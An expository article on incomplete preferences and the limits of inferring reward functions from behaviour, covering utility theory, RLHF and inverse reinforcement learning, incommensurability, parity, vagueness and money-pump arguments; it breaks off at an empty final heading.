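# Incomplete preferences and the limits of inferring reward functions from behaviour

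## Preferences, utility functions and reward functions

A person has incomplete preferences when, for some pairs of options, she neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. Economists, decision theorists and AI researchers usually assume that a person's preferences rank all her options, that one number per option can represent this ranking, and that an observer can infer the numbers from her behaviour. Many AI systems that learn what people want by watching them act, or by asking them which of two answers is better, depend on these assumptions. But real preferences may be incomplete, and even when they are complete, many sets of numbers can fit the same behaviour.

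### Preference relations

The standard model starts from a preference relation $\succsim$, where $x \succsim y$ means that a person ranks option $x$ at least as high as option $y$. She strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, written $x \succ y$, when $x \succsim y$ holds and $y \succsim x$ does not. She is indifferent between them, written $x \sim y$, when both hold. Indifference in this sense means that she has compared the two options and ranks them equally.

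Two conditions turn the relation into an ordering:

- Completeness: for any two options $x$ and $y$, either $x \succsim y$ or $y \succsim x$ (or both).
- Transitivity: if $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim z$, then $x \succsim z$.

Completeness requires a person to prefer $x$, prefer $y$ or be indifferent between them. It rules out incomparability, where neither $x \succsim y$ nor $y \succsim x$ holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, completeness is fairly compelling when the options are all investment portfolios, but much less so when someone has to compare two more people in the world learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

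A utility function represents a ranking by assigning each option a number, with $u(x) \geq u(y)$ exactly when $x \succsim y$. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. If the relation has both properties, the options can be ranked and numbered from the bottom, with tied options sharing a number. Conversely, the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, so any relation it reproduces must be too. A person with even one incomparable pair of options therefore has no utility function.

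Utilities of this kind are only ordinal, meaning that any renumbering that keeps the order is as good as the original, so their averages are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two even gambles, one between options with utilities 2 and 4, the other between options with utilities 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 may leave the ranking of the options the same, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

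### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Choices under risk need numbers that one can average. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what a person's preferences must be like for such numbers to exist. They considered preferences over lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. Write $pL + (1-p)N$ for the compound lottery that gives $L$ with probability $p$ and $N$ otherwise. The modern version of their theorem has four axioms. Completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries, are two of them. The others are:

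- Continuity: if $N \succsim M \succsim L$, there is some probability $p$ at which the person is indifferent between $M$ and $pL + (1-p)N$.
- Independence: for any lottery $N$ and any $p$ above 0 and below 1, $L \succsim M$ holds exactly when $pL + (1-p)N \succsim pM + (1-p)N$ holds.

Continuity means that, however bad an outcome is, a person would accept some gamble containing it if its probability were small enough. Independence means that her preference between two lotteries does not depend on what they have in common.

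A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability:

$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(o_i) \geq \sum_i q_i\,u(o_i)$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that $L$ and $M$ give to outcome $o_i$.

Lotteries can measure strength of preference. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens when Cardiff has a probability of 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That makes it 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and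 Cardiff is 5.

Both scales are equally correct, because the utility function is unique only up to a positive linear transformation. If $u$ represents the preferences, so does $u' = a u + b$ for any $a > 0$ and any $b$, and no other function does. The zero and the unit are conventions, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but ratios between differences in utility are the same on every scale. Utilities therefore cannot be compared between people. Two travellers who rank every lottery identically may still differ in how much the outcomes matter to them.

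People's preferences do not always satisfy the axioms. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a sure \$2,400 to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of \$2,500, a 66 per cent chance of \$2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33 per cent chance of \$2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of \$2,400. Removing a 66 per cent chance of \$2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so holding both preferences violates the independence axiom.

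Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness. They conceded that "one may doubt whether a person can always decide which of two alternatives" he prefers, and they thought this assumption more questionable than the idea of combining prospects with probabilities. They defended it partly by pointing out that the economics of the day, with its indifference curves, already required it. They also saw that a theory without it was possible, but its utilities would be many-dimensional vectors, and they set it aside as more complicated and less satisfactory. Their theorem therefore assumes completeness rather than deriving it. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) makes the same point about the later theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. Savage's first axiom already requires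 that a person can compare any two acts.

### Reward functions and Markov decision processes

Much of what people do is a sequence of actions, each of which changes what they can do next. AI researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
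- a reward function $R(s,a)$, which assigns a number to each step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, by which a reward loses weight for every step it lies in the future.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along the way,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

and an optimal policy is one that makes the expected return as large as possible from every state.

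Suppose a person lives in a small town and might move to a city, so that there are two states, town and city. Each year in town she either stays put or applies for a job in the city, and an application succeeds with probability 3/4. Once in the city, she remains there. A year of staying in town has reward 1, a year in the city has reward 2, and a year spent applying has reward 0, because applying is unpleasant. The discount factor is 0.8.

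Staying in town for ever has a return of $1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots = 5$. Living in the city for ever has a return of 10, counted from the day she arrives. If she applies every year until she succeeds, her expected return $V$ satisfies $V = 0 + 0.8\,(\tfrac{3}{4} \cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{4} V)$, which gives $V = 7.5$, so the optimal policy is to apply. With the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.5, staying has a return of 2 and applying about 1.7, so the optimal policy is to stay. An observer who sees her stay in town therefore cannot conclude that she likes the town better.

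A reward function is in effect a utility function over whole histories, where the utility of a history must be the sum of separate numbers for its steps. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this restriction works only if the description of each state contains everything relevant about the past. For example, the value of keeping a promise depends on having made it, and a reward for the present step cannot easily reflect that unless someone has built a record of promises into the state.

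### From behaviour back to preferences

Revealed preference is the idea of using this model in reverse, to infer preferences from choices. If people choose what they prefer, then someone who takes $x$ when $y$ was available ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$, and enough such choices reveal her whole ranking.

On the strictest reading of this idea, common among economists, a preference is only a disposition to choose. Preferences are then automatically complete, because anyone who has to take one of two options "reveals" a ranking of them. According to the Stanford entry, most philosophers and decision theorists instead think that a preference is a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, a person may have to choose between two options without having a preference between them, so her choice need not reveal one.

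*Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) formally models a person's preferences with two relations. The first contains the rankings she is sure of, and it is transitive but may be incomplete. The second contains whatever she picks when she has to choose between two options. It is complete because she always picks something, but it may contain cycles because some choices were hard and she might easily have chosen differently. An observer sees only the second relation, so they can't tell which choices she was sure of.

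AI researchers add a further ingredient, since nobody chooses the best option every time. To infer preferences from imperfect choices they need a behavioural model, an assumed rule that connects a person's reward function to her policy. The most common one is Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses option $c$ with probability

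$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c')])}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the expected utility of $c$ and the sum runs over all the options. In a Markov decision process the options are the actions in the current state, and the expected utility of an action is usually the expected return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes ever closer to always choosing the best option.

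In the example with discount factor 0.8, applying this year is worth 7.5. Staying one more year and applying from next year on is worth $1 + 0.8 \cdot 7.5 = 7$. She applies this year with probability 0.62 if $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 if $\beta = 10$. The formula depends only on differences in value multiplied by $\beta$, so doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves her observable behaviour unchanged.

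Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The researcher records what a person does in various states, assumes that the person is optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and searches for a reward function that makes this behaviour likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, uses comparisons instead of observed actions. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a single score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people pick. This prediction uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

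Nathan Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, that the method relies on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to justify using a single score. He thinks essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold for RLHF's preference data. Annotators' preferences drift as they work, depend on how the interface frames the question, and can be intransitive for complex answers. In his view, one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else.

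### Two objections

Lambert's list is mostly about messy data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe two limitations of reward and utility functions themselves, which would remain even if the data were clean. These functions assume complete preferences, and they are not identifiable without more structure, meaning that the data do not determine them uniquely.

Their illustration of incompleteness is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to one with material security but no political freedom. The case is easier to work with in numbers. Take four places to live, with invented scores out of ten:

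| Place | Political freedom | Material security |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 |
| A+ | 8 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 8 |
| B+ | 4 | 8 |

Anyone who cares about both freedom and security prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but many people would hesitate between A and B. A utility function cannot represent this hesitation. Suppose it is a weighted sum, with weight $w$ on freedom and $1 - w$ on security. Then A has utility $3 + 5w$ and B has utility $8 - 5w$, so the person prefers A if $w$ is above one half, prefers B if it is below, and is indifferent at exactly one half. Every other utility function, however complicated, also ranks A above B, below B or equal to it. For this reason Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard utility functions as at best approximate representations of what people prefer.

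The objection about identifiability applies even to someone who never hesitates. If we assume the weighted sum and that she makes no mistakes, her choice of A over B shows that $w$ is at least one half, but not whether it is 0.6 or 0.9. Without the weighted sum, many more utility functions fit her choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible explanation is that she gets more utility from an apple than from an orange. But a function that assigns a utility of one to exactly this sequence of purchases, and zero to any other, also fits the record perfectly, and it is useless for predicting what she would like next week. Reward functions exclude some of these degenerate candidates because rewards must add up step by step, but several different reward functions can still fit the same behaviour.

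## What it means for preferences to be incomplete

A person's preferences are incomplete if at least one pair of options is incomparable for her, meaning that she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Someone who hesitates between A, which offers political freedom, and B, which offers material security, may find them incomparable, but her hesitation alone does not show this. She may instead be indifferent, or have a preference she hasn't yet worked out. It may also be vague whether she prefers A, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald.

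Philosophers discuss such cases as examples of incommensurability, a term they use in several senses. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends keeping "incommensurable" for values that have no common unit of measurement. People can often rank things without such a unit. If someone ranks one goal above another but cannot say by how much, the goals are incommensurable in Chang's sense but still comparable.

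Options are also comparable or incomparable only in some respect. A is better than B for freedom and worse for security, but a person may be unable to rank them as places to live, all things considered. Chang sets aside pairs where the respect does not apply. The number four and a dream have no taste, so asking which is tastier makes no sense, and the failure to rank them is no evidence about anyone's preferences.

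### The small-improvement argument

A person who is indifferent between two options and a person who finds them incomparable may both say that they cannot choose, but they can respond differently when one option gets slightly better. Suppose someone gives freedom and security equal weight, so that A and B both have a utility of 5.5 and she is indifferent between them. A+, which has one more point of security than A, then has a utility of 6, so she prefers it to B. But someone who finds A and B incomparable might well find A+ and B incomparable too.

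The small-improvement argument turns this observation into a proof of incomparability. It has three premises:

1. She does not prefer A to B, and she does not prefer B to A.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.

Suppose she is indifferent between A and B. Then $A^+ \succsim A$ and $A \succsim B$, so $A^+ \succsim B$ by transitivity. If $B \succsim A^+$ also held, then $A \succsim B$ would give $A \succsim A^+$, which contradicts the second premise. So she strictly prefers A+ to B, which contradicts the third premise. She is therefore not indifferent between A and B, and since she prefers neither, they are incomparable.

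By the same reasoning, A+ and B are incomparable too, provided that she does not prefer B to A+. If she did, she would also prefer B to A. B is then incomparable with both A and A+, although she ranks A+ above A. This could not happen if she were indifferent between B and each of them, because two options that are each exactly as good as a third are exactly as good as each other.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Savage hinted at the argument in 1954, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The best-known example comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who in 1986 described a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but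 Raz thinks it would not be.

The second premise is the easiest to defend, though it can fail. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang points out that more of a good thing sometimes makes the whole worse, as when extra pleasure unbalances a life. But the argument needs only one improvement that the person would welcome, and an extra point of security with no loss of freedom is a natural candidate. Two philosophers raised a subtler objection with Chang: an extra \$1,000 a year might make a legal career better as a legal career without making it better as a career. She answers that the argument also works for two legal careers, one in corporate law and one in public interest law.

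The proof also relies on transitivity, so someone could accept all three premises and keep completeness by giving up transitivity instead. This is tempting when differences are too small to notice. A drinker may judge that her drink tastes the same after one more grain of sugar, but enough added grains will make it too sweet for her. The differences between A, A+ and B are easy to notice, so a failure of transitivity here would need another explanation.

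Most of the dispute is about the first and third premises, according to which the person lacks a preference. Raz accepts these at face value and concludes that the options are incomparable. He also thinks some relationships depend on incomparability. Many people would be indignant if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, being capable of companionship involves regarding it and money as incomparable. He doesn't think companionship is simply worth more, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that incomparability is symmetrical, whereas people who refuse to sell a friendship would gladly pay for one if they could. This looks more like a strong preference for friendship than the absence of a preference.

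Raz and his critics mostly ask whether one option is *better* than another, and a particular person's preferences may not match the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wlodek Rabinowicz defines "better" in terms of preference, so that one option is better than another if rationality requires people to prefer it. Where rationality permits a preference either way, one person may prefer A and another B, and both may have complete preferences even though neither option is better. Still, the small-improvement argument began as an argument about preferences, and each of the rival explanations has a version that applies to preferences.

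### Unknown rankings

The epistemic view is that the person has a ranking but does not know what it is. Suppose several versions of A have the same freedom score but security scores from 0 to 8, and she prefers B to the least secure version. She prefers the most secure version to B, since it is just as secure as B and much freer. If her preferences are complete and she always prefers more security, her preference switches at a single point in between. On the epistemic view, she hesitates because she does not know where that point is.

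Chang regards this as a powerful objection to the usual examples. Hard choices tend to involve very different options, which are difficult to compare, so perhaps all anyone can reasonably say about the lawyer and the clarinettist is that she is uncertain.

Chang's main counterexample is a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, based on which tastes better to you. You try both and judge that neither tastes better. You also judge that a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea would taste better than the first cup of tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what you could be missing, since you are the authority on how things taste to you. Another philosopher suggested to Chang that the memory of the coffee fades while you are drinking the tea. She replies that the example could instead use two dresses hanging side by side.

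Few important choices are like this, so Chang adds a case in which nobody has such authority. A committee has to decide which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her work so far. Its members read everything, collect opinions from around the world, argue at length and conclude that neither has shown more. According to Chang, they have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence for a ranking. Anyone who insists that a ranking exists must explain why careful people make the same mistake so often.

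She also gives a version of the small-improvement argument that does not depend on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. Suppose the salary of one of two very different careers can vary from so low that it is the worse career to so high that it is the better one. It seems that a single dollar cannot take it from worse to better, so at some salary it must be neither. If the two careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make the career whose salary varies better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better, which contradicts the premise.

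A defender of the epistemic view can reply that some dollar does make the difference, but we don't know which one. This reply is harder to accept for preferences than for value. If a preference is a judgement, it is odd to say that a person's judgement changes at a precise salary she can't identify. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, as many economists hold, she might have a preference that she would discover only by choosing.

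### Vague comparisons

The argument about single dollars resembles an ancient puzzle. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet a man who loses enough hairs ends up bald. The usual explanation is that "bald" is vague, so for some men it is neither true nor false that they are bald. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, the philosopher John Broome argues that "better than" is vague in the same way, and that this explains every case in which two options seem impossible to rank.

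He relies on a theory of vagueness known as supervaluation. A vague word has many admissible precise meanings, its sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. For example, suppose that nothing settles how much weight freedom should have in comparing places to live, except that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Each weight in this range is a sharpening, and the utilities at the two ends are as follows:

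| Place | Utility if freedom has weight 0.4 | Utility if freedom has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| A+ | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| B | 6.0 | 5.0 |

A+ is better than A on every sharpening, so it is definitely better. Neither A nor A+ is definitely better than B, and B is not definitely better than either. This looks like the pattern in the small-improvement argument, but the ranking is complete on each sharpening. It is therefore definitely true that A is better than B, worse than B or equally good, even though none of the three is definitely true on its own. The small-improvement argument requires the stronger claim that A+ is *definitely not* better than B, which is false on Broome's account.

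Nicolas Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) also criticises the small-improvement argument for failing to distinguish incomparability from vagueness. In a later paper, Chang agrees that the argument alone does not rule out vagueness and that defenders of incomparability or parity need a further argument to do so.

One of Broome's reasons for preferring vagueness is that hard comparisons seem to come in degrees. In the example, A is better than B over half the range of weights and A+ is better than B over more than three quarters of it, so A+ comes closer to being better than B. If A and A+ were both strictly incomparable with B, they would stand in the same relation to it, even though A+ is better than A.

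Another reason concerns sequences of choices, which also matter for money pumps. Suppose a person turns down A+ for B, and the next day gives up B for A. She ends up with A when she could have had A+. If B is incomparable with both A+ and A, neither choice was wrong when she made it. If the comparisons are vague, then on every sharpening either A+ is better than B or B is better than A, so she definitely made a mistake on one of the two days, though there is no fact about which.

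Broome's earlier argument relied on what he calls the collapsing principle. If it is definitely false that $x$ is better than $y$, but not definitely false that $y$ is better than $x$, the principle implies that $y$ is definitely better. He now accepts that it has exceptions, because of an example by the philosopher Luke Elson. When choosing a holiday, Elson prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and otherwise does not care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France might be better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better, and therefore definitely large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, so France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction. Broome considers the example contrived and still thinks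 the principle may hold in ordinary cases, but he no longer treats it as conclusive.

Even if "better than" is vague, some options may still be strictly incomparable. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, shows how to add vagueness to a formal model that allows several kinds of incommensurability. Some versions of A might then be definitely incomparable with B, with vague boundaries between them and the versions that are better or worse than B.

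Chang's own argument against vagueness concerns what happens when someone settles a case arbitrarily. Once we stipulate that a borderline man counts as bald, there is nothing more to find out about him, but how the lawyer's career compares with the clarinettist's still seems an open question even after we stipulate that the lawyer's is better. The argument relies on this intuition, which philosophers who favour vagueness need not share.

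### Parity

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when the first is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as the second. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". She uses "incomparable" more narrowly than economists do, only for options between which no positive relation of value holds.

Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She supposes that neither was more creative than the other and that they were not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, and ending with a very bad one she names Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi, because he is more creative. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable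 with the next sculptor up, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since none of the three familiar relations holds between them, some other relation must.

Chang recognises that the principle about small differences does not always hold. Suppose a person ranks one place above another only if it is better on at least one score and worse on none. She ranks B, which scores 3 for freedom and 8 for security, above a place that scores 3 for both. If the second place's freedom score rises to 3.1, she can no longer rank them. Chang restricts her principle to cases where people weigh one consideration against another instead of following such a rule. But whether a person can weigh freedom against security is often what is in doubt.

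Like the argument about dollars, this argument moves from one end of a series to the other in tiny steps, so it may rely on a vague word. Chang denies that "comparable" is vague, because things do not seem comparable to a greater or lesser degree. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that her defence fails and that the argument does rely on vagueness.

Derek Parfit made a similar proposal earlier. He compared two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. The second poet is slightly better than the first, yet neither poet is better or worse than the novelist. Parfit called the first poet and the novelist "roughly equal". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not think this imprecision came from vague words, and he expected it to remain even if we knew all the facts.

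The difference between parity and incomparability matters most to those who think a choice is justified only if the options are comparable, because they can allow a justified choice between options on a par but not between incomparable ones. A preference relation $\succsim$ cannot express this difference. If a person regards A and B as on a par, neither $A \succsim B$ nor $B \succsim A$ holds, so her preferences are incomplete in the economists' sense and no utility function represents them, whether Raz or Chang is right. On the epistemic view, by contrast, she has a utility function but does not know what it is, and on Broome's view, which appeals to vagueness, there is a range of utility functions and no fact about which is hers.

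### Imprecise tastes and imprecise beliefs

So far the person has known exactly what each place is like, and any incompleteness has come from her tastes. A person may also be unable to rank two options because she does not know what they will lead to.

Suppose she gives freedom and security equal weight and has no doubts about this. B's utility is 5.5 whatever happens. A has a freedom score of 8 as before, but its security will be 7 if its economy recovers and 1 if it doesn't, so its utility will be 7.5 or 4.5. If the probability of a recovery is $p$, A's expected utility is $4.5 + 3p$, which exceeds B's when $p$ is above one third. But her evidence is poor, and she is only willing to say that $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, which puts A's expected utility anywhere from 4.8 to 6.

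Under a rule proposed by the economist Truman Bewley for such cases, a person has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and she prefers one act to another only if its expected utility is higher on every distribution in the set. A and B are therefore incomparable. They also pass the small-improvement test, because an extra point of security, whether or not the economy recovers, raises A's expected utility to between 5.3 and 6.5, and she still can't rank it against B. So the test can detect incompleteness, but it can't identify the source.

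Information can separate the two sources. If a forecaster she trusts puts the probability of a recovery at 0.4, A's expected utility is 5.7 and she prefers it to B. No forecast would help someone who knows that A's scores are 8 and 3 and B's are 3 and 8, but cannot decide how much freedom is worth. A person with imprecise beliefs but precise tastes can rank all certain outcomes and all lotteries with known probabilities, whereas someone with imprecise tastes may be unable to rank even two certain outcomes. Cailloux and Destercke describe a similar division between two fields of research, one on choices between known options that differ on several criteria and the other on choices under uncertainty about the state of the world. Many real decisions, including emigration, involve both multiple criteria and uncertainty.

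An observer's lack of data is also different from incompleteness. Cailloux and Destercke give the example of an analyst who scores options on three criteria and knows only that a person prefers (0,0,2) to (0,4,0). If the analyst assumes that a criterion doesn't matter when two options score equally on it, the analyst can infer that she also prefers (3,0,2) to (3,4,0), but nothing about how she compares (1,1,1) with (0,2,2). She may have a firm preference there, and the analyst could find out by asking.

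Other gaps would remain however many questions the analyst asked. Cailloux and Destercke describe a simplified version of ELECTRE III, a method for helping people make decisions. It ranks one option at least as high as another if the first scores at least as well on two of the three criteria and does not fall two or more points behind on any. The option (1,1,0) beats (0,0,2) on two criteria but falls two points behind on the third, while (0,0,2) wins on only one. The rule therefore ranks neither option at least as high as the other, even though it is completely specified.

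### Individuals and groups

A group can fail to rank two options even though each of its members ranks them. Chang mentions the view, common among economists from the 1930s onwards, that nobody can compare one person's well-being with another's. Economists who accept this can still use a Pareto rule, which ranks one situation above another if it is better for at least one person and worse for none. If two people have well-being levels of 10 and 9 in situation A, and 9 and 10 in situation B, the first person prefers A and the second prefers B, so the rule does not rank A and B. If the first person's level in B rises to 10, the rule ranks B above A.

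A group's incomplete preferences have the same form as those of one person who cannot weigh freedom against security, with the group's members in place of her considerations. But each member may choose without hesitation, and members can vote, bargain or compensate each other, which a person cannot literally do with her own conflicting considerations.

Pooled data can make disagreement between people look like incomplete preferences. Suppose that 50 people firmly prefer A to B and 50 firmly prefer B to A. All of them prefer A+, which is A with one more point of security, to A, but the improvement doesn't change anyone's choice between A and B. The group therefore splits evenly both between A and B and between A+ and B. The totals would be roughly the same if all 100 people preferred A+ to A but found B incomparable with both, and picked at random when they had to choose. The first group's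 totals satisfy the premises of the small-improvement argument although no member has incomplete preferences, so the argument has to be applied to one person at a time. Asking the same people again would help to tell the groups apart, because members of the first would repeat their answers and many members of the second would not.

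## Whether rationality requires complete preferences

Many people may have incomplete preferences without being justified in having them, just as many people hold inconsistent beliefs. The main argument that such preferences are irrational is that a person who has them can make a series of exchanges that leaves her with something worse than she could have kept.

Philosophers call this a money-pump argument. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) introduces the idea with the example of a new professor in 1955. He prefers a full professorship at \$5,000 to an associate professorship at \$5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at \$6,000, but he also prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. A dean charges him \$20 each time he swaps a job for one he prefers, and after three swaps he has his original job back and is \$60 poorer.

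The professor could have avoided this by thinking ahead, so Gustafsson sets a stricter standard. A money-pump argument has to show that an otherwise rational person would pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew every offer in advance. Otherwise her loss might be due to ignorance rather than her preferences.

### The pump for incomplete preferences

Suppose a person lives in A+. She can move to B, and from there to A. She knows this from the start. She prefers A+ to A but finds B incomparable with both, as in the small-improvement argument. If she moves twice, she ends up in A, which is just as free as A+ but less secure. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, credits this example to Chang.

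The argument that her preferences are irrational has four premises:

1. When two options are incomparable, she may choose either. So she may leave A+ for B, and she may leave B for A.
2. Past choices do not matter. What she may choose now depends only on what she can still get.
3. It is irrational to end up knowingly with something worse than she could have kept for free.
4. If a set of preferences leads to irrational conduct in any possible situation, it is irrational in every situation.

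Few people ever meet such a series of offers, but given the fourth premise, this does not matter. Gustafsson thinks that whether someone is rational should not depend on which situations she happens to face, and he is not arguing that complete preferences are useful. Most of the dispute is about the other three premises.

Indifference between A+ and B would protect her, because she would then prefer B to A and refuse the second move. Gustafsson also counts a preferential gap as indifference if any worsening of one option would make her prefer the other, since the difference between such a gap and indifference would have no practical effect.

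The premises show only that she may lose. If she moves to B and stays there, she has given up A+ for something she does not consider worse. An exploiter could not rely on her to continue, and might end up having only swapped one place for another. Gustafsson agrees that this is an implausible way to exploit anyone, and constructs a money pump that leaves her no choice.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

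He first asks which of the two moves was the mistake. In his view, a series of choices is irrational only if at least one of the choices is irrational, or if the person's beliefs or preferences were already at fault. The move from B to A cannot be the mistake, because she does not prefer B to A, and A+ is no longer available. If she stayed in B because she had given up A+, she would be letting a sunk cost influence her. He concludes that the mistake was leaving A+.

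Gustafsson also holds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person in fact does later. Leaving A+ is therefore a mistake even if she then stays in B. A rational person with incomplete preferences must take a safe option if going on might leave her with something worse and could not leave her with anything better.

Her caution keeps her in A+ in this example, but someone can exploit it. Suppose she has A+ and knows that an exploiter will make her up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one. Let A− be a place that scores 8 for freedom and 2 for security, one point less for security than A. Suppose also that her gap is wide enough to make A+, A and A− all incomparable with both B and B+.

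| Offer | What she gets for A+ | Where refusing may lead | What a cautious person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A− or B+ | Accepts |
| 2 | A− | B+ | Either |
| 3 | B+ | A+ or B | Accepts |
| 4 | B | A+ | Either |

She works backwards from the last offer. A+ and B are incomparable, so she might accept B or refuse it. Refusing B+ at the third offer might therefore leave her with B, which is worse, and could not leave her with anything she prefers to B+, so she would accept B+. The second offer would then be a choice between A− and B+, which are incomparable, so she might take A−. Refusing A at the first offer might therefore leave her with A−, which is worse, and would otherwise leave her with B+, which she does not prefer to A. So she accepts A, although she could have kept A+ by refusing all four offers.

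If Gustafsson is right about caution, she has to lose here. He adds that a longer series of such offers could cost her a large sum. A short-sighted person would avoid the loss, because she would just compare A with A+ and refuse. The pump works on someone who thinks ahead and cannot trust herself to refuse A− later. If she could trust herself, she would have no reason to settle for A.

### The blocking policy

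Thornley proposes a policy that would let an agent with incomplete preferences trust herself, which is never to choose an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. If she has given up A+ for B, she then refuses A, because she ranks it below A+. Refusing A doesn't go against her preferences, since she does not prefer A to B.

The policy also blocks the four-offer pump. She will not take A− after refusing A, or B after refusing B+, so refusing A can lead only to A+ or B+. She prefers A+ to A and does not rank B+ below A, so she refuses the first offer even if she is cautious.

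Thornley argues that the policy will never force her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she can either take $x$ or go on to a choice between $y$ and $z$. She goes on, and the policy then forbids $y$ because she prefers $x$ to $y$. The policy would conflict with her preferences only if she also preferred $y$ to $z$. But then, by transitivity, she would prefer $x$ to $z$. Going on could only have led to something worse than $x$, and she would have foreseen this and taken $x$. Thornley says that the proof extends easily to longer series of choices.

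He mainly disputes a claim that AI safety researchers often make, that "coherence theorems" show that any agent which does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy when a better one is available. He goes through the theorems they cite and finds that none of them shows this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem establish which preferences a utility function can represent, and do not concern losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict a person's degrees of belief, not her preferences. The complete class theorem, which concerns policies that no other policy beats, assumes complete and transitive preferences.

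Money-pump arguments connect preferences with losses, but Thornley points out that they depend on assumptions one can reject. If the money-pump argument for completeness fails, so do Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, because completeness is one of their premises.

The policy requires giving up the premise that past choices do not matter. Suppose two people live in B and have exactly the same preferences. If one of them gave up A+ to get there and the other did not, the policy allows only the second to move to A. Gustafsson would object that A+ is equally out of reach for both. Later in his book, he considers sticking to a plan and rejects it as a solution.

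But the charge of honouring sunk costs seems weaker here than usual. Someone who finishes a bad meal because she has paid for it does something she would rather not do. The policy never requires this. An agent who follows it uses the past only to choose between options that her present preferences leave open, and she has to choose between them somehow. She could flip a coin instead, but then she might end up in A.

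### Petersen's choice rule

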